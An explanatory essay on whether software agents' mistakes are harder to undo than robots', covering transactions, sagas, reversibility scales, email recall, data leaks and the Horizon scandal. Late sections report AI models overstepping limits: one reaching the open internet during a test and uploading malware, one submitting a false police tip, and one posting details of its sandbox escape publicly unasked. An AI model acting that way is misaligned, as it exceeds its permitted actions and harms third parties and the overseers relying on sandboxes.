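# Can software agents' errors be harder to undo than robots' errors?

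## What does the claim say, and what view does it oppose?

The claim is that a software agent's errors can be harder to undo than a robot's. A software agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as email, databases or payment services. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or applies force in them under program control. Engineers who compare the two usually hold the opposite view, that software errors are easier to undo, because they can restore a computer to a saved state but not a room.

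If a household robot drops a cup, it can pick the cup up again, or the owner can sweep up the pieces and buy another. A software agent that handles a law firm's correspondence might pick the wrong name from the address book and email one client's confidential file to a different client. The firm can delete its own copy of the message, apologise, and ask the recipient to delete the file, but it cannot undo the disclosure if the recipient has already read the file.

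### The common view

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a position paper on robots run by general-purpose AI models, compares coding agents with robots on eleven points. On failure and recovery, it lists version control (a record of every earlier version of a file), snapshots (saved copies of a system's state) and retries for coding agents, and collisions, damage and a physical state that nobody can roll back for robots. Rollback returns a computer system to an earlier recorded state. The paper argues that the physical world has no general equivalent, so safety checks on a robot must come before the action, in a layer of control that does not depend on the AI model.

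Much of this worry comes from training and testing. A developer can copy a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) many times, let the agent fail in every copy and throw the copies away. When a robot practises in a real kitchen, a person or some other routine has to put the kitchen back after each attempt. Brendan Tidd, a roboticist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, similarly told Radcliffe and Green (2026) that every attempt changes the starting conditions for the next. He called errors in text-based systems "relatively low-stakes" because a model can give a wrong answer, adjust and try again almost at once, whereas a robot can't immediately recover from a wrong action.

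The software in Tidd's comparison is a chatbot, though, and a chatbot's wrong answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes chatbots from agents with tools on this basis. A chatbot's failure is bad information that the reader can notice and discard, whereas an agent with tools deletes records, submits forms and triggers payments, and the consequences may persist whatever the agent does next.

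*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes a more careful version of the common view. It says that physical systems generally lack "an exact, inexpensive reset mechanism". A spilled chemical, a damaged component or a contaminated sample may take a lot of work to put right, and sometimes can't be put right at all. This claim allows that people often repair things, and it doesn't imply that every digital system has such a reset. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that follows AI agents from operating computers to operating robots, adds that physical recovery is hard because a failed action can change the positions of objects, the condition of materials and the supply of tools all at once, without leaving a complete record of what changed. The robot has to work out what state it is in before it can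 plan a way back.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) states the contrast as "Physical systems are not Git repositories", referring to the standard tool for version control. The paper then lists three things that restoring a database snapshot cannot erase: a robot collision, a shipment and a human decision. Only the collision needs a robot, since a purchasing agent can trigger a shipment and an email can prompt a human decision.

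Two of these sources concede part of the opposing case. Grid Robotics chose the sandboxed coding agent for its table because software agents are most mature in that setting, but it adds that agents that browse the web or operate a computer's screen also face environments they cannot always roll back. It calls this irreversibility "milder" than a robot's. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that uses logged pages to back out of wrong clicks, then warn that this does not make digital actions universally reversible, because outside services, permissions and final transactions can also prevent an agent from undoing them. Both sides accept that a coding agent in a sandbox can undo most of what it does. They disagree about agents whose tools reach outside the sandbox, and about whether the irreversibility those agents face is "milder" than a robot's.

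### The opposing argument

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, thinks that the boundary between digital and physical tasks matters less than one within digital work. Some actions on a computer have legal, financial or reputational consequences that spread through human institutions and that nobody can undo, which Li calls consequential irreversibility. Li's simplest example is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. Li also lists the irreversibility of physical action among the obstacles that robots face, so the essay does not rank one kind of error above the other. An argument that software errors can be harder to undo than robots' errors needs three premises.

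One reason software agents' errors can be hard to undo is that many of their effects leave the system that could roll them back. Operators can restore their own machines, but a sent email is on the recipient's server, a payment is in another bank's ledger, and a published file is on the computers of everyone who downloaded it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore asks designers to describe undo by its consequences as well as by the command, since reverting a local file does not retract a release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that the call has already copied. The clearest case is the disclosure of information to someone outside the system. As Vanlightly observes in *Remediation*, an email can't be unread once the wrong recipient has read it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported agent failures, describes a group of cases in which the effects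 fell on people outside the interaction and the agent could not undo them.

An error can also be hard to undo when its effects stay inside the system, because software can destroy what a rollback would need. A column in Communications of the ACM about software in general gives the example of a lost cryptographic key, which leaves strongly encrypted data unreadable to its owner. It also describes a backup that fails halfway and partly overwrites the previous one. If the main disk then fails, no complete copy remains.

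The argument also assumes that a robot's reach, meaning everything one error can affect before someone stops it, is limited to what the robot can get to. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains that industrial safety standards developed from this assumption, since engineers who can map a robotic arm's path can limit its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. The same article warns that this is harder with robots that invent their plans on the spot, using the kind of AI model behind chatbots. Software agents do not have this physical limit. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes them as working at machine speed, with customer-service agents dealing with millions of users every day.

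Strictly, reach concerns the size of a harm, not its permanence, but it matters here because a widespread error can be harder to repair. A clerk can correct one wrong letter with a telephone call. If a million wrong letters go out, it may be impossible to correct them all before the recipients act on them, even though any one of them would be easy to correct.

The remaining premise is that software also acts on the physical world, through actuators, the motors, valves and beam controls that turn a software command into a physical effect. It does this on the largest scale through industrial control systems, the computers, sensors and actuators that run a plant, pipeline or power grid. *Physical AI* itself counts an adaptive traffic-management system and a program that controls the magnets around the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor as possible examples of its subject, though neither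 looks like a robot. An error by such a program can do harm as permanent as any done by a robot arm. But every robot is also software attached to actuators, so whether a valve controller's accidents count as software errors or robot errors depends on how the controller is classified.

### A weak reading and a strong one

The claim that software agents' errors are harder to undo has a weak and a strong reading, and evidence for one does not support the other.

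On the weak reading, the claim is that a software agent's mistake is sometimes permanent when a comparable robot's mistake is not. A few well-documented pairs of mistakes would establish this. The misdirected file and the dropped cup are a candidate pair, and the more careful versions of the common view are consistent with such cases.

On the strong reading, software agents' errors are usually harder to undo than robots' errors. This is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires a count of the errors that software agents make in ordinary use, the share of those that proved permanent, and the same two figures for robots. A list of alarming incidents can't provide these figures, because people report disasters but tend to forget errors that were quickly reversed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works bearing on agents that carry information over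 from one task to the next, and found that 27 of them dealt with rollback. That count measures what researchers write about, not how often a deployed agent's error is permanent, though it does suggest that few people have been checking.

### What counts as undone

Restoration means returning the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoration: the earlier state is fully recorded, whoever restores it has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. Compensation is a later action, such as a refund or a correction, that makes up for an effect without erasing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. An effect is irreversible when people can neither restore the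 earlier state nor adequately compensate for the change with the means available.

The cup can fit any of the three categories. Picking it up unbroken is restoration, and buying a new one is compensation. If it was the owner's only keepsake from a grandmother, a new cup may not be adequate, and then the loss is irreversible. No technical test can settle whether a replacement is "adequate".

Papers about agents do not all use "irreversible" in this sense. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the system that runs the agent cannot restore the earlier state on its own, which makes every sent email and public post irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses the word only for actions that cannot be compensated for, or whose compensation costs too much. A mistaken payment that the recipient's bank agrees to send back the next day is irreversible by the first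 definition but may well not be by the second.

The same ambiguity arises in robotics. *HarnessPAI* (2026) describes a robot arm in a kitchen benchmark that may knock over a pot, and classes the mistake as irreversible because the arm cannot recover from it within that attempt. In an actual kitchen, a person would stand the pot up again. Counting outside help for robots but not for software, or the other way round, would decide the comparison before any cases were examined. The comparison should allow the same kinds of outside help on both sides, such as a colleague, a bank or a repair shop.

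Irreversibility is also separate from an error's severity, reach and likelihood. Severity is how bad an effect is, whether or not anyone can undo it. In July 2025 an AI coding tool made by Replit deleted a database without permission, which was severe, but saved checkpoints allowed a reversal, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). An error can reach many people and still be simple to remedy, as when a shop's website shows every visitor the wrong price for an hour and the shop honours no orders at that price. An error can also be rare but irreversible. An agent might misdirect only one transfer in a million, but that transfer may be impossible to recover.

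Risk frameworks increasingly distinguish the stakes of an action from its reversibility. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* rates the two separately, and Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action may do serious harm before anyone can compensate for it. Li gives an economic reason for treating irreversibility separately, drawn from Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when consequences are uncertain, keeping the option to act differently has a value of its own. An irreversible step gives up that value even when its expected outcome is good, because nobody can use what they learn afterwards to choose again.

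### Which agent, and which robot?

The answer depends on which software agent is compared with which robot. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a scoring sheet for organisations to rate their own agents from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions, including reversibility. In its illustrative profiles, physical agents such as autonomous vehicles and surgical robots score 3 for reversibility, the worst score, while agents that handle transactions score 1, which the sheet defines as "fully reversible". The physical agents also score 3 for "blast radius", the scale of potential harm, and the transaction agents score 1. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the premise about reach.

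Other frameworks disagree sharply about money. Partnership on AI lists starting a financial transaction as irreversible, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives the same grade to releasing a wire transfer, while grading a draft memo as fully reversible. The disagreement seems to come partly from what the agent is allowed to do. The profile by Liu and colleagues gives transaction agents the lowest mark for authority to act, which their sheet reserves for agents that only read or advise, but the accompanying text describes transaction agents as executing purchases and payments. A payment may be harder to undo than a recommendation to pay an invoice, which is easy to withdraw.

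Similarly, both sides of the wider argument tend to choose examples that favor them. People who hold the common view tend to compare a sandboxed coding agent or a chatbot with a robot near people or hazardous materials. Their opponents tend to compare an agent that has access to email and a bank account with a household robot holding a cup. If the household robot instead holds a pan of boiling oil with a child in the kitchen, and the agent has access only to a folder of drafts, the robot's errors become the harder ones to undo. A useful comparison has to specify what the agent has permission to do, how much force the robot can apply and who is standing near it.

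## Why can some computer actions not be rolled back?

An agent's permissions matter because a computer can reverse only some of the actions they allow. Database engineers had to work out which ones decades before anyone built software agents, because banks and airlines needed records that would survive crashes and clerical mistakes. The distinction they made between reversible and irreversible actions does not match the one between digital and physical actions.

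### Commit and abort

A database transaction is a group of changes that must all happen or not happen at all. To move $100 between two accounts, a bank's program subtracts $100 from one balance and adds $100 to the other. A crash between the two steps would make the money vanish, so the database treats them as one transaction. If the transaction commits, both changes become permanent, even if the machine fails a moment later. If it aborts, the database undoes any change already made.

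*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) explains how a log lets a database undo a transaction. Whenever the database changes a record, it logs the old and new values. To abort a transaction, it goes through that transaction's log entries and restores the old values. After a crash, it can use the new values to repeat committed changes that were lost.

The database also has to hide the changes from other transactions until the commit. If a second transaction reads the new balance, approves a loan based on it and commits, the first can no longer abort cleanly, because the loan already depends on that balance. Databases commonly prevent this by locking the records until the transaction ends.

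Gray divides actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. The system can undo protected actions, such as an ordinary change to a database, and must do so if the transaction aborts. Nobody can undo real actions once they have happened. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, which have physical effects that the system's log cannot reverse.

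Gray also counts the commit as a real action. Anyone who finds a mistake after the commit has to correct it with another transaction, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. If an employer underpays someone, for example, it makes a second payment, and the first one stays in the books. An operator could still restore last night's copy of the whole database, but that would also erase every correct transaction since.

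An agent may have no chance to abort a change. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents change data in SQLite, a small database program. The tool committed each change before it reported back, so when the researchers gave the command to roll back, no transaction was open to abort.

### Output that has left the system

Since a system cannot undo a real action, Gray's method postpones it. A program that wants to dispense cash first writes the instruction in a log. The system carries out the instruction once the transaction commits, or drops it if the transaction aborts. Each instruction has a number, so a system that crashes halfway through the logged instructions can start again without paying anyone twice.

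Long-running programs spread over several computers have a similar problem. These programs regularly save their state as checkpoints and restart from one after a crash. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that if one computer returns to a point before it sent a message, the computer that received the message has to go back too. Otherwise, it would hold a message that nobody had sent. That second rollback can force a third, and in the worst case the whole computation returns to its beginning.

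This is wasteful, but it works as long as every recipient can roll back. A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover the banknotes it has given a customer. So before the system sends output to such a device, it must make sure it can recover the state it was in when it sent that output. Otherwise it might restart with no record of cash it has already paid out. Engineers call this the output-commit problem. Solving it slows output, because the system must first save enough information to recover that state.

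Recording an agent's actions protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong client and then crashes, a well-designed system will have a record that the agent sent it. Without that record, the agent might send the file again. Restoring the agent's own state doesn't affect the copy in the client's inbox in either case.

### Compensating steps instead of rollback

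In some tasks, an agent can't postpone every outside action until the end. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer who may later cancel. Each booking is a transaction with another company. Once it is complete, the travel agent can't abort it and can only ask for a cancellation. The travel agent also can't safely leave all the bookings until the last moment, because the hotel dates depend on which flights are available.

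Long tasks of this kind were the subject of Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*. Their main concern was speed, because a transaction that runs for hours can keep other transactions waiting for the records it has locked. They proposed splitting it into smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, that commit one at a time, and they called the whole sequence a saga. For each step, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

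- the whole sequence runs: T1, T2, …, Tn
- the sequence stops after some step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order: T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

If a saga books a flight and a car but then finds no hotel room, it cancels the car and then the flight.

Compensation does not have to restore the database's old state, and sometimes it should not. Suppose a flight has 40 reserved seats. The saga reserves one more, then another customer reserves one, bringing the count to 42. To cancel its reservation, the saga has to subtract one, which leaves 41. If it restored the old count of 40 instead, the other customer's reservation would no longer be counted.

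With this method, other people can see and act on the intermediate steps. If the saga briefly reserves the last seat, the airline may turn away a passenger who then buys a ticket elsewhere. Cancelling the reservation frees the seat, but the airline has still lost the sale.

Garcia-Molina and Salem thought that programmers could compensate for more actions than one might expect. Someone who sends a mistaken letter can send a second one explaining the problem, and someone who prints a mistaken cheque can ask the bank to stop payment. They conceded that if a transaction fires a missile, there may be no way to undo it. If the compensating program itself contains a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor reverse it. One of their answers was to have a programmer fix the program by hand.

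Companies still use sagas, and Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for software engineers, likewise warns that compensation may fail and leave the system in an inconsistent state. It also describes a saga's point of no return, called the "pivot" transaction. If a step fails before the pivot, the system can compensate for the completed steps. After the pivot, the system has to finish the saga, so the remaining steps should be safe to repeat until they succeed.

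### Two classifications for agents

Researchers adapted these ideas to language-model agents in 2026. *Revisable by Design*, from April, deals with users who change their minds while an agent is working, but the same reasoning applies when a user discovers that the agent has made a mistake. It puts every action into one of four classes:

- Idempotent (I): the action changes nothing in the outside world, such as reading a file.
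- Reversible (R): another action exactly cancels it, such as deleting a file that the agent has just created.
- Compensable (K): nothing exactly cancels it, but a further action leads to an acceptable result. The examples are a sent email, followed by a correction, and a booked ticket that the agent cancels for a fee.
- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it costs too much. The examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data that nobody has backed up.

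"Idempotent" is a slightly misleading name for the first class. In computing, it normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the paper's formula requires only this. Marking an order as paid would meet that requirement, even though it changes the order. The written definition excludes such actions, so it is a better guide than the formula.

The paper then defines a reversibility ratio, ρ(T), for a task T as the number of available tools in classes I and R divided by the total number of available tools. The agent can exactly undo all of its possible actions if ρ(T) is 1, and none of them if ρ(T) is 0.

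The paper's central proposition is that when an action conflicts with what the user now wants, the consequences depend on the type of action. An idempotent action leaves nothing to undo, so the cost is zero. Undoing a reversible action has the cost of the opposite action, which is usually small. Once a compensable action has happened, some cost of compensation is unavoidable. After an irreversible action, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the user.

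Each case of the proof follows directly from the definition of the class, so the proposition can't be used to determine whether a particular email or payment is compensable. It is useful for showing where improvement has to come from. A more capable model can't unsend an email that an agent has already sent, but developers can add a way to cancel an action, choose tools with exact inverses, or arrange the task so that the irreversible steps come late.

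In November, Waghmare and Sufi gave three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outside involvement. An action may meet only some of these. For example, an audit log might record exactly which access rights an agent removed, but only an administrator has the authority to give them back. An agent that publishes a web page by mistake may have both the old version and the authority to restore it, but restoring it doesn't reverse the disclosure if strangers have already read the page.

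Their scale has five classes. R0 actions have no effect on outside state, and R1 actions meet all three conditions. R2 actions can be compensated for at a limited and predictable cost. R3 actions need a human, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work to recover from, and they include changes to physical state. R4 actions are irreversible and include any intended delivery of content to outsiders.

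The two schemes therefore classify a sent email differently. *Revisable by Design* calls it compensable because the sender can issue a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put an email to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Their rules forbid moving a disclosure to a lower class.

Neither rule suits every email. If an agent tells a customer that a shop opens at nine when it opens at ten, a prompt correction may repair the whole error, so the second rule is too strict. The first rule is too lenient if the agent sends the customer someone else's medical records, because a correction can't undo what the customer has learned. The strict rule is safer for software that can't judge the contents of a message, but it will count many harmless errors as permanent.

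### What the registry and the recovery tests found

Waghmare and Sufi applied their scale to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. They placed 333 tools, or 62%, in R0, the level for tools that can't change anything. Of the other 203, they put only 31 in R1 and 115, more than half, in R4, the level for tools that can do something irreversible.

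That partly supports the argument that agents' actions often can't be rolled back, but it doesn't show how often agents make permanent mistakes, because the registry counts tools, not uses or errors. It also starts from the broadest effect each tool can have, so a tool that can run any change on a database is in R4 even if an agent uses it only to correct a spelling.

The labels are drafts that the authors prepared with AI assistance, and the check on them was weak. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi gave 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, which the authors accept is not independent agreement.

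The R1 labels held up worst in the review. Of the 34 sampled tools labeled R4 in the registry, 30 kept that rating, but only one of the 31 labeled R1 did. The other 30 moved to classes that are harder to undo. This suggests that the registry overstated how many actions an agent can exactly restore.

The authors also tested recovery directly. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file and the researchers tried to undo the edit in three ways, using four versions of the text:

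| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later work lost | No change; left for a person to resolve | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work lost | No change; left for a person to resolve | No change; left for a person to resolve |

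In all four versions, the saved copy was always complete, but restoring it destroyed any edits a colleague had made to the file since the copy was saved.

Git, the version-control tool, had similar problems. An agent's ordinary commit (a saved version) was easy to undo with a command that steps back one version. But if a colleague had committed in the meantime, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the end of the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress.

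In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created usually returned the database to its starting state. But if someone had added a row to the table before it was deleted, that row was lost too. Comparing the database before the agent acted and after the deletion would not have revealed the loss, because the database looked the same both times.

The researchers had better results with the tool that commits every change at once. If they saved the old value beforehand, they could restore it later, even if someone had changed a different row in the meantime. If someone had changed the same row, their procedure kept the newer value. The registry puts this tool in R4, but saving the old value first made some of its supposedly irreversible changes easy to reverse.

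These tests cover a few situations chosen in advance, with two or four versions of each. They show how an undo can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

### An order that needs five tools

Consider a bakery whose agent takes orders for cakes. It can read the calendar, edit a delivery schedule that is under version control, set a flag that marks an order as confirmed, charge a card, and email the customer. By the definitions in the two papers, the tools fall into these classes:

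| Tool | Class (I, R, K, X) | Class (R0 to R4) | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | I | R0 | Nothing to reverse |
| Edit the schedule | R | R1 | Return to the earlier version |
| Set the order flag | R | R1 | Clear the flag |
| Charge the card | X once the payment settles | R2 if the bakery can refund it at a known cost | Refund the customer |
| Email the customer | K | R4 | Send a correction |

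The two schemes rank the charge and the email in opposite orders, but this doesn't change the ratio. One tool is idempotent and two are reversible, so ρ = (1 + 2)/5 = 3/5.

Suppose a customer wants a cake on Sunday, when the bakery is closed. If the agent charges the card and sends a confirmation email before it checks the calendar, the bakery owes the customer a refund and an apology. If the agent checks the calendar first, it has nothing to undo. If it notices the problem after editing the schedule and setting the flag, it can still restore the earlier version and clear the flag without the customer knowing. The agent should therefore charge the card and send the email last.

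The ratio is 3/5 whichever order the agent chooses, so it is the same for the careful agent and the careless one. It also counts tools instead of uses. *Revisable by Design* infers that a run of n steps should contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard to undo. For the bakery, that would be at least four in every ten steps. But an agent that reads the calendar six times and uses each of the other tools once takes ten steps, and only two of them are hard to undo. The inference fails when an agent uses its harmless tools more often than the others.

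A simulation in the same paper ran a task 8,400 times, introducing a change of plan at one of four points in each run. If the change came before any compensable or irreversible action, the agent lost no completed work. If it came after all of them, an agent that went back only as far as the first conflict discarded 2.1 steps on average, while one that restarted the task discarded 7.7. A scripted program replaced the language model and the tools were simulated, so the figures compare the two recovery methods but do not measure losses in a real business.

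The order of the two final steps also matters. The bakery's agent should charge the card before it sends the confirmation email, because the email would be false if the bank declined the card. In Microsoft's terms, the charge is the pivot and the email is a step that the agent can retry. If the agent isn't sure whether the email went out, it needs something like Gray's numbered instructions, or the customer may get two emails.

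This arrangement works only if clearing the flag undoes everything that setting it did. If setting the flag also sends a courier to collect the cake, clearing it later will not bring the cake back, so that step should move to the end with the charge and the email. An agent's developers may not know about such a connection if another team built it.

Putting the permanent steps last helps only if someone finds the error before those steps run. If the agent has misread the customer's address and nobody checks it, the confirmation will go to the wrong person however late the agent sends it. Some tasks also need an outside action in the middle. If the customer hasn't said which day she wants the cake, the agent has to email her before it can continue.

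## Can a sent message or leaked data be taken back?

If the bakery's agent has just emailed the wrong customer, the bakery may still be able to stop the message. Email and chat programs offer several functions that look like an undo button, but most of them act after the message has arrived.

### Delay, recall and deletion

Delayed sending is the most reliable of these functions because the message hasn't left yet. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds each email for five to thirty seconds, and a user who cancels in that time gets the draft back. Gray's method for cash dispensers likewise delays the action that nobody can reverse.

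The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A person may spot the wrong name just after pressing the button. An agent that has picked the wrong client from an address book has no particular reason to check again twenty seconds later, and an agent that sends mail through Gmail's programming interface doesn't get the delay. A firm could hold its agent's mail for an hour while a person reviews it, but that would also delay every correct email.

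In Microsoft Outlook, a sender can recall a message after delivery, which removes it from the recipient's mailbox. This works only if both mailboxes belong to the same organisation and are on Microsoft's servers, so it fails for outsiders, who are often the people who shouldn't have the message. Older versions of recall removed only unread messages. The current version can also remove a message that the recipient has opened, though by then the recipient knows what it said.

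Chat apps can remove a message from the recipient's phone because one company supplies the program at both ends. WhatsApp lets users delete a message for everyone for about two days after sending it. The sender's phone sends the other phones an instruction to remove the message, and the recipients see a notice that it was deleted, which may make them curious. The instruction doesn't remove screenshots, forwarded copies or backups.

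None of these functions changes what a recipient has already done. Someone who has read the message remembers it, and someone who has copied it has a version the sender can't find. If a customer has read the wrong opening hours and driven across town, deleting the email won't undo the trip. In such cases, Waghmare and Sufi's third condition for restoration isn't met, because an outsider has seen or acted on the change.

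A correction may still repair a false message, but misdirected messages are often accurate, which leaves nothing to correct. When the law firm's agent sends one client's file to another, a second email saying "please ignore this" may prompt the recipient to open the file.

The law can sometimes limit what a recipient does with information, though it can't make them forget it. In US federal civil cases, if one side hands over a privileged document by mistake and says so, the other side must return it, set it aside or destroy it, and may not use it until the judge has ruled on the claim. This compensates for the mistake, and may be enough if the document matters only in court. The rule works because the recipient is a party to the case and the judge can penalise misuse. A stranger who receives the same document may not be under any court's supervision.

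### Which leaked data can be replaced

Leaks also differ in whether the owner can make the leaked data useless.

A leaked password becomes useless once its owner changes it. Likewise, an administrator can revoke in minutes the access keys that software agents use to reach databases and payment services. This is about as close as anyone can get to undoing a disclosure, but it doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. If a stranger has already used a leaked key to copy a customer database, revoking the key only prevents further access, and the stranger still has the copy.

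A medical record is sensitive because it contains true information about a particular person. After a leak, the hospital can issue a new patient number, but the patient still has the same diagnosis, and an employer or relative who has read the record still knows it. People who have read leaked private messages likewise still know what they said. A court may award damages for the leak, but money can make up for a lost job more easily than for the hurt caused when a brother reads what his sister wrote about him.

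Many kinds of data are harder to change than a password but, unlike a diagnosis, can still be changed. A bank can replace a card number within days, while a person can change a home address only by moving. Some secrets lose their value on their own. A company's profit figures are worth a lot to a trader on the evening before publication and almost nothing a week later.

People use fingerprints like passwords but can't change them after a leak. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, discovered that intruders had stolen the background-check files of 21.5 million people. It first estimated that the files included 1.1 million people's fingerprints, then raised the figure to 5.6 million in September. The agency could offer those people free credit monitoring, but it couldn't replace their fingerprints.

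No software agent caused that theft, and it isn't clear how much harm the stolen prints have done. The agency said at the time that experts thought the ability to misuse them was limited, but that this could change as technology developed. So the risk from a stolen fingerprint may grow for as long as its owner lives, because the owner can't change it like a password.

An organisation can avoid having to replace leaked fingerprints by requiring a card or a code as well as a finger, or by no longer accepting fingerprints. These measures stop a stolen fingerprint from working as a password on its own, but they don't protect somebody who works abroad under a false name, whom a border officer with the stolen file could identify by a scan at the airport.

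### The chance of removing every copy

When data can't be replaced, the only remedy left is to delete the copies. Suppose n people each hold one copy, and each independently has a probability p of permanently deleting it when asked. The chance that every copy is deleted is pⁿ.

| Holders (n) | p = 90% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
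| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

Even if each recipient independently has a 95% chance of deleting their copy, the chance that all copies are deleted falls below one half at 14 recipients. At 99% each, it falls below one half at 69 recipients, and a mailing list can easily have more members.

The holders in this calculation are independent, but in practice they may not be. If one administrator runs the mailboxes that hold all 100 copies, a single command may delete them all, and the case is closer to n = 1. This is why recall works fairly well inside a company. Other features of real leaks make them harder to undo than the table suggests. Holders can pass copies on, so n may grow while the sender is still writing to the first few. The sender usually has no list of who has a copy, and has to take each recipient's word that it is gone.

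Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) describes how quickly copies can spread from a single upload. During a cybersecurity test, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet and uploaded malware, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed. Leaked data poses the same problem, because deleting the original does not remove the copies. If each of the 15 copies had an independent 95% chance of being removed, the chance of removing them all would be 46%.

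A robot can also disclose information, for example by delivering a patient's paper file to the wrong office. But there is only one file, and a nurse who gets there before anyone has opened or photographed it can take it back. By the time an emailed file arrives, there are several copies, because the sender, the recipient and often their backup systems each keep one.

### A false tip and an unrequested post

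On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website that Philadelphia's police use to collect information from the public. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page that listed the murder, it filled in the tip form, indicating that it might know something about the case.

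The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the department.

Almost everything about this error could be undone. The police could leave the entry or delete it, and no investigation had started. The only evident loss was the time they spent looking for it. But the police were protected by the spam label, which neither Anthropic nor the model had anything to do with. If the tip had reached a detective in July, 81 days would have been long enough to interview witnesses, question a suspect or raise a family's hopes. A correction in October could have ended that line of inquiry, but it could not have restored the lost time or undone the family's disappointment.

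Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four categories of behaviour it found, and says that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". The company was judging its own models, but the police account of this tip supports that assessment. Fortune also mentions a separate incident in which a model should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them. Submitting a form turns a draft that can be discarded into a message in someone else's records.

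The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, lists a case in which an agent disclosed real information. In a test, an Anthropic model was told to escape from a sandbox and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its escape on several publicly accessible websites without being asked. Anthropic disclosed the incident in April 2026 and said the model had not accessed its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or the company's internal systems.

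The owners of those websites can delete the posts, but they can't delete what people who already found them remember or have saved. Like a leaked password, though, a description of a security hole can be made less useful to an attacker. Once engineers close the hole, the description is of little use. The available evidence doesn't establish that anyone later misused the details. If the model had posted a client's medical history in the same places, the owners could still have deleted the posts, but engineers would have had no similar way to make the remaining copies less harmful.

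### Horizon

The Philadelphia tip did little damage because nobody acted on it, but the British Post Office acted on false figures from its accounting software for more than a decade.

The software, called Horizon, recorded the money that went in and out of local post offices. Postmasters, who ran these branches, had to make up any shortfall. From 1999 onwards, bugs sometimes made Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist. The *Introduction* (2025) to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report found that some employees of Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, had known before its launch that it could produce false data. Postmasters began to complain almost at once, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

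Horizon was not a software agent. It contained no AI model and, like a chatbot, did harm only through people who relied on its output. Vanlightly sees the same risk in agents that only gather and process information.

A false shortfall is one of the easiest errors to fix while it is still a number in a ledger, because an accountant can add a correcting entry. If the postmaster has already paid, the Post Office can return the money with interest. But once the Post Office had used the number to suspend somebody and then prosecute them, a correcting entry could not undo most of the consequences.

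The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimated that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. Prosecutors charged another 50 to 60 who were not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters, more than it took to court. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for redress.

Families told the Post Office that 13 people had taken their own lives because of Horizon's false shortfalls. Six of the 13 were former postmasters. Williams said he did not have the medical evidence to find that Horizon caused these deaths, but he would not rule it out "as a real possibility". At least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office, and ten of them had attempted it.

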